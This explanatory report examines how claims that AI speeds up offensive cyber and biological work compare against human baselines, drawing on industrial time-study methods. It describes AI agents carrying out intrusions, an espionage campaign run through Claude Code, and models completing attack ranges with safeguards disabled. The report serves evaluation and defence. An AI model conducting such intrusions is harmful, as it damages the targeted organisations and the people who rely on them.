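# Human baselines for claims that AI speeds up offensive cyber and biological work

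## What a claim of AI speed-up compares

A human baseline is people's measured or estimated performance on a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's performance. For claims about speed, the baseline is how long people take to finish the task. Human baselines are particularly important in offensive cybersecurity (breaking into computer systems) and in biological work that could help someone make a weapon, because governments and AI companies want to know whether AI makes attacks quicker or easier. Their evidence comes from competitions, simulated networks, laboratory experiments and accounts of real attacks, and it often doesn't include how long people take to do the same work.

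In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that Claude surveyed the targets' systems in "a fraction of the time" that a team of human hackers would have taken. That could mean half the time or a thousandth of it, because the announcement gives no hours for either Claude or the human team. It also doesn't give the team's size or level of skill.

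Defenders make similar claims. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026 and used language models to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it did "in hours what would usually take days". That could mean a twofold speed-up, if eight hours replaced two eight-hour working days, or a fortyfold one, if three hours replaced five 24-hour days. Siddik (2026) examined this account in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of research on AI agents that can carry out attacks, and found no comparable human-paced baseline and no common measure of the tempo of attack and defence. Siddik concluded that such accounts show a need for faster defensive work but do not establish a measured advantage for either side.

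### Where the times come from

Most published human times for cyber tasks come from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the player proves success by finding a hidden string called a flag. The player might have to break a weak cipher or reconstruct how a program works. Each challenge is self-contained and a computer can check the answer, so a single contest yields many human times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a contest that drew 403 teams, 158 of which solved at least one challenge.

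Real intrusions are longer attack chains, in which each step depends on access that the attacker gained earlier. To test whole chains, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a range called The Last Ones, which involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. This estimate leaves out any time a real attacker would spend staying hidden, because the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that evaluations should now include active defenders, partly because AI agents may soon solve nearly all the available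 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

In biology, the nearest equivalent is the wet-lab study. Participants do physical laboratory work with liquids, cells or other biological material, rather than answering questions on a screen as in cheaper studies. Researchers record whether the work succeeds and how long it takes. Much of that time is spent waiting for cells to grow and deliveries to arrive, which good advice can do little to shorten.

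### Three comparisons under one name

"Faster than a human" can refer to any of three comparisons, and they answer different questions.

An evaluator can compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone, to find out whether the AI could do the job unaided and how soon it would finish. AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest range, provide the AI half of such a comparison. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke through in every completed run. The headline of Constantin's news report, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took 15.4 hours, so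 the speed-up over any given human time is almost three times as large if one uses the fastest run instead of the median. The headline gives no human time, so readers can tell from it that the model can do the work, but not whether five hours is fast.

Another type of study gives some people access to AI, withholds it from others, and compares the two groups. The difference is uplift, the change that access to AI causes in what people achieve or how fast they achieve it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned, is a study of this type on people below the level of expert attackers. Uplift matters for assessing misuse by a particular kind of person, and it can't be inferred from the AI's performance alone. A model that never finishes an attack by itself may still save a novice a week of reading, and an expert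 may save very little time with a model that finishes quickly. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to the two conditions by chance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define "uplift" in ways that contradict one another. RAND researchers used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while AISI used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the difference between one model version and another, a comparison that doesn't involve a human.

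Human time can also measure how difficult a task is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* assigns every task in one of its test suites the time that a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

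That statement is careful, but it is not a claim about speed, because it gives no time for Claude, which might have needed one minute or two hours. Similarly, a report that a model completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones describes how hard the attack was, but is easily misread as a report that the model saved somebody 20 hours. Human time is only a rough measure even of difficulty. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

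### Clock time and working time

The speed-up ratio is the human time divided by the AI or AI-assisted time for the same finished work. A ratio of 4 means that the work took a quarter of the time with AI, and a ratio below 1 means that people were faster without it. If the estimate of the human time is twice the true value, the ratio will also be twice what it should be.

The estimate of human time also affects cost comparisons. An April 2026 blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, used AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which the model had then completed in 3 of 10 attempts, to estimate a cost of $2,900 to $3,500 per success. It compared this with a human expert who needs 14 hours, at a cost of $1,750 to $2,625, and concluded that the human was cheaper and at least as quick. If the human instead needs 20 hours, AISI's figure, the cost at the same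 hourly rates is $2,500 to $3,800, and the human's price advantage disappears.

A speed-up can be measured in elapsed time or labour time. Elapsed time runs from the start of a task until the finished work is accepted. Labour time is the number of hours people spend working on it. Suppose a security tester starts a job at nine on Monday morning, works for six hours and gets stuck on a question for a specialist, who is busy until nine on Thursday and then takes two hours to finish the job. The elapsed time is 74 hours and the labour time is 8. Now suppose the tester asks an AI model instead, checks its answer, and finishes on Monday after 7.4 hours of continuous work. The elapsed time fell by a factor of ten, while the labour time fell from 8 hours to 7.4, a factor of 1.08. Both figures are correct, but the first matters to an organisation trying to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it,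 and the second to one working out how many jobs its staff can take on in a year.

AISI tried several ways of looking for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments and found that AI analysis of the source code took the most human time. The analysis was easy to set up, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model output. But the analysis produced a mass of reports, and only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important ones.

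Confusing the two kinds of time can produce very large ratios. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of AI security agents and reports that they were 11 times faster than people overall. Many of the human times came from Hack The Box, a website where people practise on single challenges and on whole vulnerable machines. The site's "first blood" is the time of the first player or team to succeed. Compared with first blood, the agents were 346 times faster on 18 challenges but only 0.59 times as fast on 11 machines.

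Most of the 346 comes from three challenges that the site labels "very easy". Two have first-blood times of 2 days and 7 hours, and the third has a time of 4 days and 19 hours. It is unlikely that anyone worked for days on a very easy puzzle. The clock probably ran while hardly anybody was trying, so these times would include very little labour. Without the three, the ratio for the remaining fifteen challenges is about 20. The same three also account for nearly two-thirds of the human time behind the overall figure of 11, which drops to about 4 without them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves regarded the machines, where competition among players is much stronger, as the more realistic test.

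The paper also suggests that its agents could do even better by working on all 11 machines at once, since a single researcher had been able to watch many runs in parallel. The agents might then finish within 6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the best human teams. But the 16 hours is the sum of 11 separate human times. Human teams can also work in parallel, and the longest of those times was 6 hours and 16 minutes, so the agents' advantage in elapsed time almost disappears when both sides are measured the same way. Running agents in parallel does save labour, since one person watched work that would otherwise have occupied several teams, but the paper gives no ratio for that saving.

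The gap was smaller when people and AI agents attempted the same challenges in a live contest. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports that the AI teams, including CAI's agents, were about as fast as the top human teams. The human players attributed their speed to long experience of CTF contests and familiarity with standard techniques.

### The parts of a complete claim

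A reader can check a speed-up ratio only if its authors say what went into it. The table lists the details they need to give, alongside the corresponding details for the overall figure of 11.

| Part | What to state | The figure of 11 from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which tasks, and how the evaluators chose them | CTF exercises in seven categories, from "very easy" to "insane" |
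| Finished result | What counts as done | A captured flag |
| People | How many, how skilled, and whether the time is a typical or a best one | The best human performer on each exercise |
| Their tools | Software, reference material and any AI | The same set-up as the agents, though many times come from an outside website |
| AI system and budget | Model, version, surrounding software, and limits on attempts, tokens or money | The best combination of model and agent design for each exercise, with at most 100 exchanges with the model |
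| Success rate | How often each side finishes | Absent from the headline figure |
| Uncertainty | A range around the ratio | Absent from the headline figure |

The finished result deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an AI agent can record a short time simply by stopping. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that professionals kept submitting vulnerabilities throughout the time they had, while one agent declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and another in just under two hours. The ratio of the professionals' time to an agent's would measure speed-up only if both had found the same things. The study also measured how long the professionals were active, defined as having typed within a three-minute window, and found that active time did not correlate with success.

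Few claims of AI speed-up are complete. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for human baselines and applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of AI models. They judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI.

Decisions still rest on these comparisons. AISI tracks cyber capability to help the government prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. AI companies use evaluations to decide which safety measures a model requires. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Neither condition depends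 on how long a human would take, so results for AI alone, such as those from Zero Energy, can bear directly on the decision. Constantin reports that AISI took them as support for the "Critical" rating.

Other thresholds do depend on a human baseline, because a model crosses them by increasing what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many of these don't specify whether people in the baseline already have AI. Someone who works with last year's model will probably gain less from this year's than someone who has never used AI, so the same model could cross the threshold if the baseline is people without AI but not if they already have it.

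## How industrial engineers set a standard time

A standard time is how long a qualified worker needs for one unit of work, using a stated method at a normal pace, with allowances for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delay. Industrial engineers usually set it by time study, in which an observer times people at work with a stopwatch, then corrects the figures for the workers' pace and for interruptions that a short study would miss.

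Frederick W. Taylor developed the technique at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, where he became a foreman in 1885 and decided that his men were producing less than was fair to the company. *Standard data from work-factor predetermined times* (Martin, 1961) reproduces Taylor's own account. He divided a job into elementary movements, dropped the useless ones, and timed several skilled workmen at each of the others to find the quickest and best way of making it. He then added up the times and added percentages for delays, rest, and a good workman's newness to the job. Because the total combines the best version of every movement, it may be shorter than the time any of those workmen took for the whole job. Later engineers aimed for a pace that an ordinary trained worker could keep up all day.

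At about the same time, Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor, began studying workers' movements, first in bricklaying. He and his wife, Lillian Gilbreth, filmed people at work and concluded that all manual jobs consist of 17 basic motions, which they named "therbligs". A photograph in Gilbreth's *Applied Motion Study* shows somebody painting marks on a model of a movement to record its timing and direction. For years Taylor's followers thought the Gilbreths' laboratory work impractical, and the Gilbreths' followers thought stopwatches crude. Martin thought each side needed the other, because motions take time. The International Labour Office's handbook *Introduction to work study* (4th edition, 1992) covers both time study and motion study under the name "work study".

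### Fixing the job before timing it

A standard time applies to only one method, so if somebody finds a shorter way to do the job, the engineer has to study it again. In *Motion and Time Study*, a guide for managers and unions, Pigage and Tucker (1954) advised engineers to settle the method before timing the job. They had noticed that people on the same job often produce at different rates because they use different methods, not because some work faster. In one of their examples, a worker straightening a welded bracket spent much of the time handling it, often with one hand idle, until an engineer made a simple block to hold it in place. The block would have changed the measured time even though the worker's pace stayed the same. Two security testers' times can differ for the same reason if one runs a ready-made scanner and the other reads source code.

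According to an ISO technical report (2021), the engineer first establishes the correct content of the work, then designs a standard method, and then measures the work. The engineer records the method, tools, equipment, workplace layout, working conditions, setup, and any occasional tasks. Pigage and Tucker suggest checking whether somebody could reproduce the job from this description and whether it includes everything the worker has to do.

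The engineer also defines the unit of work by its state before and after. For a drilling job, the input might be a blank pin in a supply box and the output a pin with a hole through it in the tray of finished parts. If one study starts the clock when the worker picks up the pin, and another when he or she goes to fetch the box, they will report different times under the same job name.

King Saud University's *Introduction to Work Measurement*, a set of lectures for engineering students, defines a standard time as the time allowed for an average worker, whom engineers often call a "qualified worker". This person is representative of the people who do such jobs, and has learned and practised the task enough to do it consistently through a whole shift. The definition excludes beginners, whose times are still falling, and prevents engineers from treating the fastest worker as typical. According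 to the lectures, the best performer among large numbers of workers produces about 2.3 times as much as the worst. An engineer who timed only one person, without checking where that person fell in the range, could therefore get a time more than twice as long from the slowest worker as from the fastest.

### Splitting the job and timing the cycles

Observers usually split a job into elements, such as picking up a pin, clamping it and drilling a hole, and time each one separately. Martin explains that this can reveal when a worker lingers over some parts and skimps on others, and it lets the observer judge the worker's pace on each part.

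Each element needs a start and an end that anyone can recognise, such as the sound of a part hitting the bench or the click of a relay. Engineers separate work that the person controls from work that a machine controls. They also separate elements that take the same time on every job from those that vary with the product. In soldering, the time to position the iron depends on the worker, while the time to solder a joint depends on how many wires meet there. An element should be short, but a person with a stopwatch can't reliably time anything under about 0.03 or 0.04 minutes (roughly two seconds).

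The observer can let the watch run through the whole study and find each element's time by subtraction, or reset it to zero after each element. Resetting saves arithmetic, but it lets an observer leave an element out, deliberately or not. With a continuous record, the element times have to add up to the total, so any missing time shows. But Pigage and Tucker found too little proof that either method was better.

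After timing a number of cycles, the engineer averages them and then decides what to do with odd readings. *Performance Rating*, a lecture from NPTEL, an Indian series of engineering courses, gives 24 timings of a laboratory technician analysing processed food in a canning factory. One reading is 40 seconds, and the rest fall between 15 and 23. The lecture treats readings more than 50% above the average, or more than 25% below it, as abnormal. The average of all 24 is 20.04 seconds, so the limits are 30.06 and 15.03. The rule removes the 40 and also a 15, which is only 0.03 seconds below the lower limit. The remaining 22 readings average 19.4 seconds.

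Pigage and Tucker would have kept every reading unless the observer had noted at the time that the worker did more or less than the method required. This seems safer than a fixed cut-off, which removes slow cycles without anyone finding out why they were slow, even though they may be a normal part of the job. Pigage and Tucker also wanted the readings for each element to form a bell-shaped curve before they trusted the average. The skewed times common in security work would often fail this test.

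The number of cycles depends on how much the times vary. The average of n cycles has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual times. For 95% confidence the margin of error is z = 1.96 standard errors. If the engineer wants that margin to be no more than a fraction k of the mean, the number of cycles is

n = (z·s / (k·mean))²

Suppose the mean is 4.0 minutes, the standard deviation is 0.6 minutes and the engineer wants to be within 5%. Then n = (1.96 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 4.0))² = 5.88², which is 34.6, so 35 cycles are enough. Halving the margin to 2.5% takes four times as many, about 139. The number of cycles also rises with the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 4.0 minutes, as large as the mean, the engineer would need 1,537 cycles for the same 5% margin.

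The 35 cycles are enough to estimate the observed worker's average time, but they don't show whether that worker is fast or slow compared with everyone else who could do the job. The engineer could time many workers to find out, but the traditional solution is to time one or a few and have the observer judge their pace.

### From observed time to standard time

The observer expresses the worker's pace as a percentage of a defined normal pace. This is the performance rating, and it converts the observed time into a normal time:

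normal time = observed time × performance rating

If a worker takes 4.00 minutes at a pace that the observer rates at 110%, the normal time is 4.00 × 1.10 = 4.40 minutes. The normal time is longer because someone working at the normal pace would need more time than this faster worker. The direction of the correction is easy to get wrong. *Choosing The Right Performance Rating Method* (Ahmad, Abu Bakar and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct formula but later states that the observer reduces the time of a worker rated at 120%, although multiplying by 1.2 increases it.

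Nobody works without a pause for eight hours, so the engineer then adds an allowance, A. There are two conventions for doing this. If A is a percentage of the normal time,

standard time = normal time × (1 + A)

and an allowance of 15% gives 4.40 × 1.15 = 5.06 minutes. If A is a share of the whole working day,

standard time = normal time ÷ (1 − A)

and the same 15% gives 4.40 ÷ 0.85 = 5.18 minutes. Under the second convention, 72 minutes of a 480-minute day go on rest and delays, and the other 408 are enough for about 93 units. Under the first, the worker has to produce about 95 units and has 63 minutes off. King Saud University teaches the first formula, and Ahmad and colleagues use the second. The difference is only 2% here, but it grows with the allowance: at 30%, the results are 5.72 and 6.29 minutes. A standard time that comes with an allowance of "15%" is therefore ambiguous unless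 its authors give the formula too.

### Rating the pace

Most of the argument about time study concerns the rating. The simplest system is speed rating, in which the observer compares only the person's speed with a mental picture of the normal pace. On the 0–100 scale, 0 is no activity and 100 is the standard pace of a qualified, motivated worker.

Engineers share that mental picture by tying it to something familiar, often walking, but they don't all choose the same speed. King Saud University gives 3 miles per hour on level ground as an example of standard performance. Users of the 0–100 scale commonly take 4 miles per hour as 100, so a person walking at 3 would score 75. If that person covers a distance in 12 minutes, the normal time is 12 minutes by the first benchmark and 9 by the second.

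Companies usually base a standard time on a slower pace than average so that most of their workers can meet it fairly easily. King Saud University gives the typical multiplier as 1.30, so the standard time is 130% of the mean time that an average worker can keep up through a shift. A speed-up ratio that used this standard time as the typical human time would be 30% too high.

Engineers at the Westinghouse electrical company developed the Westinghouse system, also called levelling, in 1927. It divides the judgement into four factors: skill, effort, working conditions and consistency. The observer grades each factor in words, from "poor" up to grades such as "superskill". Each grade has a set positive or negative value, and the rating is one plus the sum of the four values. The table below gives the range for each factor and the grades of an invented worker whose rating is 110%, as in the earlier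 example.

| Factor | Highest value | Lowest value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | +0.15 | −0.22 | +0.08 (excellent) |
| Effort | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.05 (good) |
| Conditions | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.03 (fair) |
| Consistency | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 (average) |
| Rating (1 + sum) | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The grades make it easier to see why two observers disagree, but each grade is still a judgement. Ahmad and colleagues point out that judging four things instead of one may even add bias.

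Two other rating systems try to rely less on the observer's judgment. In objective rating, the observer judges only pace, then multiplies that rating by a difficulty factor from a table. The table covers how much of the body is used, foot pedals, use of both hands, eye-hand coordination, the care needed in handling, and weight. In synthetic rating, the engineer looks up published times for a few elements of the job and divides them by the observed times. In an NPTEL example, three elements give ratios of 91%, 98% and 97%, and their mean, about 95%, becomes the rating for all the manual work in the cycle. The one machine-controlled element stays at 100% because the worker's pace doesn't affect it.

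### How accurate raters are

Observers learn to rate a worker's pace by watching films. In 1950 an American professional body, the Society for Advancement of Management, issued benchmark films of 24 operations on eight reels. The sixth reel, held by the footage archive Periscope Film, includes a scene of someone moving marbles into a box. The instructions call for projecting it at exactly 960 frames per minute, because a projector running 10% fast would make every worker look 10% faster. Trainees can compare their ratings of such films with a reference value and with one another's ratings, and recalibrate from time to time.

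Training helps, but Ahmad and colleagues still found significant variation between observers, and note that one observer may set different standard times for the same task on different occasions. Tiredness and an earlier impression of the worker also affect ratings. Observers often give "flat" ratings, marking everyone too close to 100, so that slow workers are rated too high and fast ones too low. People also move their hands along slightly different paths when they change pace, so the speed an observer sees is an imperfect guide to the time a movement takes.

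Scott-Grant, a work-measurement consultancy, claims in *Performance Rating explained* that ratings are accurate to within 5% when analysts have trained properly and regularly renew their certificates. This is a practitioner's claim about its own profession, not an experimental result, so it is better read as what good raters might achieve than as what average raters do. Even an error of that size changes the standard time. If the worker in the example deserved 105% instead of 110%, the standard time would fall from 5.06 to 4.83 minutes. Timing more cycles wouldn't correct this, because the same observer would probably make the same mistake each time.

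### Types of allowance

The largest allowances are usually for personal needs, fatigue and delay. For personal needs, such as going to the toilet or getting a drink, both sets of lectures give 5%, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. For fatigue, NPTEL considers 4% adequate for light seated work in good conditions, while King Saud University gives 5% for light to medium work and 20% or more for heavy work. Delay allowances cover only interruptions that workers can't prevent, such as a broken machine, missing parts or a wait for instructions.

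Delays happen at random and are harder to estimate than the rest. An engineer can estimate them by watching the job for an entire day or by checking at random moments what people are doing. Scheduled breaks such as lunch are usually counted separately from these percentages, so a careful user checks that nobody has counted a break twice.

Other allowances deal with particular circumstances. A contingency allowance, which should not exceed 5%, covers problems with the task or its equipment. Rework allowances cover items that turn out faulty for reasons beyond the worker's control. There are also policy allowances, which exist to protect earnings. Workers whose pay depends on output can't earn more by hurrying while a machine sets the pace, so some employers add a percentage to the machine's time in compensation. The formula then has two parts:

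standard time = manual normal time × (1 + A) + machine time × (1 + machine allowance)

A job might have 2.00 minutes of manual work and 3.00 minutes of machine time, with an ordinary allowance of 15%. Its standard time is 5.30 minutes if the employer applies the allowance only to the manual work, and 5.75 minutes if the employer applies it to both parts. The extra 0.45 minutes may be only additional pay, with no corresponding work or delay. In that case, it should be left out when comparing how fast people and AI systems finish a job.

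### Setting a time without a stopwatch

Engineers can also build a standard time from published tables, with a predetermined motion time system. They list the basic motions in a job, such as reaching, grasping and moving, look up the normal time for each, and total the times. They then add the usual allowances. In the Work-Factor system, which Martin favoured, the time for a motion depends on the body part used, the distance, the weight or resistance, and the amount of control needed.

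With the tables, the observer doesn't need to rate anyone's pace, and the engineer can set a time before production starts and analyse movements too brief for a stopwatch. But whoever compiled the tables still had to judge what pace was normal. Making that judgement once for everybody, instead of in each study, makes results more consistent, though not necessarily right for a particular workplace.

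Standard data is a similar method that uses larger units of work. A factory keeps the normal times of elements from its earlier studies and combines them when a new job contains the same elements. The method requires a large collection of past times that apply to the new work.

In work sampling, the engineer visits at random moments, notes what each person is doing, and uses each activity's share of the visits to estimate its share of the time. If people are writing reports on 300 of 1,000 visits, the estimate is 30% of their time, with a 95% margin of about 2.8 percentage points if the visits are independent. To calculate the time per report, the engineer also needs to know how many reports were finished. If a team works 400 hours in a fortnight, spends 30% of that time on reports and finishes 40 reports, it has spent 120 hours on them, or 3 hours per report.

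One observer can cover many people this way, and the jobs don't need to be repetitive, so the technique suits offices. *A work sampling investigation of white collar workers (female-clerical)* (2022), a 1958 thesis that its author later put online, applied it to clerical staff. The thesis describes how to choose observation times from a table of random numbers, reading four digits at a time. The first digit gives the day, the second the hour and the last two the minute. An observer can also visit at regular intervals, provided the work has no cycle that might coincide with the visits. For example, if the post arrives on the hour, an observer who always visits on the hour will overestimate how much time staff spend opening letters.

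According to King Saud University, work sampling is less accurate than the other techniques for measuring standard times, but more accurate than old records or an experienced person's guess. Records of previous jobs, such as workers' time cards, are cheap and come from real conditions. But they don't show how efficiently people worked or how much of the recorded time they spent waiting. The first-blood times on Hack The Box are records of this kind and have the same shortcomings.

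Estimation, in which a foreman says how long a job ought to take, comes last in King Saud University's ranking. It may be the only choice for work that nobody has done yet or that would be too expensive to repeat, and AISI used expert estimates for most of the tasks in its time-horizon suite. These estimates can still be useful, but they are a different kind of evidence from measured times.

### The learning curve

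A standard time describes somebody who has already practised. People take longer the first time, and the improvement often follows a learning curve, in which each doubling of the number of repetitions cuts the time by a constant percentage. On an 80% curve, the time after each doubling is 80% of what it was before. If the first attempt takes 10 hours, the second takes 8, the fourth 6.4, the eighth 5.12 and the sixteenth about 4.1. For any attempt n,

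time for attempt n = time for attempt 1 × n^b, where b = log 0.8 / log 2 ≈ −0.322

The third attempt therefore takes about 7 hours and the hundredth about 2.3. Each repetition saves less time than the one before. The second attempt takes 2 hours less than the first, while the hundredth takes only a little over half an hour less than the fiftieth. The 80% rate is only an illustration. Engineers estimate the rate from the job's own records, and a curve fitted to one job may not suit another.

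Taylor had already allowed for this by adding a percentage for a good workman's newness to the job. He thought the percentage should be large when the job was a long sequence of many different elements that workers seldom repeated. A cyber intrusion fits that description fairly well. Factories still make similar corrections. NPTEL mentions allowances of up to 15% for people who do several small batches a day and never get past the initial learning period, and training allowances that shrink to zero as a new worker improves.

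On the 80% learning curve, a person's first attempt takes nearly twice as long as their eighth, and both are valid human times for the task. A ratio of 4 against the first attempt would be about 2 against the eighth, so reports of a baseline need to include how much practice the participants had on that task and on similar ones.

### Objections and replies

Critics have complained about the amount of judgement in time study for over a century. In 1914 R. F. Hoxie, who studied scientific management for the United States Commission on Industrial Relations, listed 17 factors in time-study practice that people could vary at will. Martin considered the list just as valid in 1961. An engineer can reach a preferred answer through the choice of worker, the treatment of odd readings, the rating and the allowances, and readers can't detect this from the result, even if it is given to several decimal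 places.

Defenders of time study reply that raters' judgement can be standardised and checked. Pigage and Tucker, who conceded that rating had often been unsatisfactory, wanted every rater in a plant to use the same demonstrable example of the standard pace, preferably one that management and workers had agreed on. When a standard is built from predetermined times, a second engineer can check it by going through the same list of motions. These measures make raters more consistent, but the raters can still share a mistaken idea of the normal pace.

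The disputes are sharper because standard times affect pay. Where workers earn more by beating the standard, they gain from a generous time and their employer gains from a tight one. People may also work differently while being timed, and some unions have resisted time studies altogether. Pigage and Tucker's answer was to explain the study to the workers, invite their ideas, and treat their acceptance of the final time as one test of its success. Managers and unions often negotiate the allowances too, so a published standard time can be partly a settlement between the two sides rather than purely a measurement.

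Time study suits repetitive manual jobs, and this is the most important objection to using it for cyber and biological work. An observer can see whether somebody is moving boxes slowly, but can't tell whether a programmer who stares at a screen for ten minutes is tired, distracted or close to solving the problem. Ahmad and colleagues make this point about speed rating. When a job requires significant mental effort, they argue, slowness may come from the task and not from a lack of effort. They also find objective rating less effective for cognitive or creative work, which makes sense because its difficulty factors concern hands, feet, eyes and weight. Predetermined times have the same gap, since the tables don't include the time it takes to come up with an idea.

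Another problem is that a person can discover a given flaw in a program only once, whereas a worker can drill the same kind of pin 35 times. The engineer therefore has to time many people once each, or one person on many similar problems. Either way, differences between the people or problems get mixed up with ordinary variation from one attempt to the next.

Pigage and Tucker thought that motion study could apply to any job, including office work, and much of the wider procedure does carry over to problem-solving. An evaluator can write down the permitted tools and methods, define the starting point and the finished result, choose people who have learned the work, and separate human work from time that a machine or a growing cell culture controls. Work sampling can also show how a security team divides its week between finding flaws, checking reports and waiting for access. The pace rating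 is much harder to apply, because an observer has to be able to see how fast someone is working. Without a pace rating, an evaluator can leave the observed times unadjusted and show how widely they vary across several qualified people. This requires more participants, but nobody has to judge how fast they were thinking.

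## Choosing the tasks to time

A speed-up ratio applies only to the tasks that were timed. If an evaluator times people and an AI system looking for flaws in a program, the ratio covers only that step, and a claim about whole intrusions also needs times for the other steps. The evaluator should therefore start with the operation the claim is about, then choose tasks that represent its parts.

### Dividing the operation into steps

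The evaluator defines each step by its input and its accepted output, as with a factory job. The table lists these inputs and outputs for an invented operation in which a security team tests a company's network with permission.

| Step | Input | Accepted output | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the network | The company's name and the agreed limits | A list of systems that the company confirms | 15 |
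| Find a flaw | The list of systems | A flaw that a second tester can reproduce | 25 |
| Get in | The flaw | Working access to one machine | 20 |
| Reach the target | Access to one machine | Access to a named database | 30 |
| Retrieve the data | Access to the database | A marked file from the database | 10 |

Each step's output is the next step's input, which makes unequal comparisons easier to spot. If a person starts from the list of systems and an AI system starts from a confirmed flaw, they have done different work, even if both gain access to the same machine.

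Evaluators can take the steps to time from existing models of cyberattacks. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages, from reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target, to "actions on objectives", such as copying data. MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed catalogue of attackers' aims and methods, based on real attacks.

### Looking for bottlenecks

Timing every step of every kind of attack would cost too much, so evaluators have to choose. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for bottlenecks, the stages that human attackers find hardest and that AI might make much cheaper.

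They began with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident databases and expert advice. From these they chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing and attacks through previously unknown flaws, favouring attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They then considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against more targets. They commissioned 50 new challenges for the bottlenecks. The last step of their method is to combine the results into a "cost differential score", which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

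Completion times measure only some of what makes a stage difficult. A stage might take an expert one afternoon but be impossible for a novice who lacks the required knowledge. In a timing study, this bottleneck would appear as failed attempts by novices rather than as a long completion time.

Rodriguez and colleagues list time to completion, compared with a baseline, as something an evaluator could measure, but their own results are success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. It did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, where it solved 40% of the challenges. It solved about 6% of the challenges on exploiting flaws. An evaluator can therefore use the framework to choose which steps to time, but the times still have to be collected.

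Bottlenecks also move as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on single tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 52% on evasion. The two sets of challenges are different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but evasion was the earlier model's best area and is now a relatively weak one. An evaluator who picked steps in early 2025 would probably need to redo the selection.

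This framework focuses on the stages where AI is likely to help most, because its purpose is to help defenders decide where to concentrate their efforts. The average speed-up over those stages will therefore be higher than the speed-up for the whole operation. To calculate the overall speed-up, the evaluator also needs the hours for the stages that the framework leaves out.

### Why a fast step need not make a fast operation

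Suppose AI takes over the first two steps in the table, which take people 40 of the 100 hours, and does them 20 times faster. Those 40 hours become 2. The other 60 don't change, so the operation takes 62 hours and the speed-up is 100/62, or about 1.6.

In general, if f is the share of the original time that AI takes over, and s is the speed-up on that share, then

whole-operation speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

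If a task originally takes 1 unit of time and AI speeds up a fraction f of that time by a factor of s, the untouched work still takes 1 − f and the work that AI does takes f/s, so the new time is (1 − f) + f/s. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of the operation that AI does | AI 20 times faster | AI 200 times faster | AI takes no time |
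|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20.0 |

If a step normally takes 40% of an operation's time, speeding it up 200 times instead of 20 barely shortens the whole operation. Doubling the step's share to 80% makes a far larger difference to the overall speedup. Readers can therefore learn little about the whole operation from a huge speedup on one step unless the report also gives that step's share of the time.

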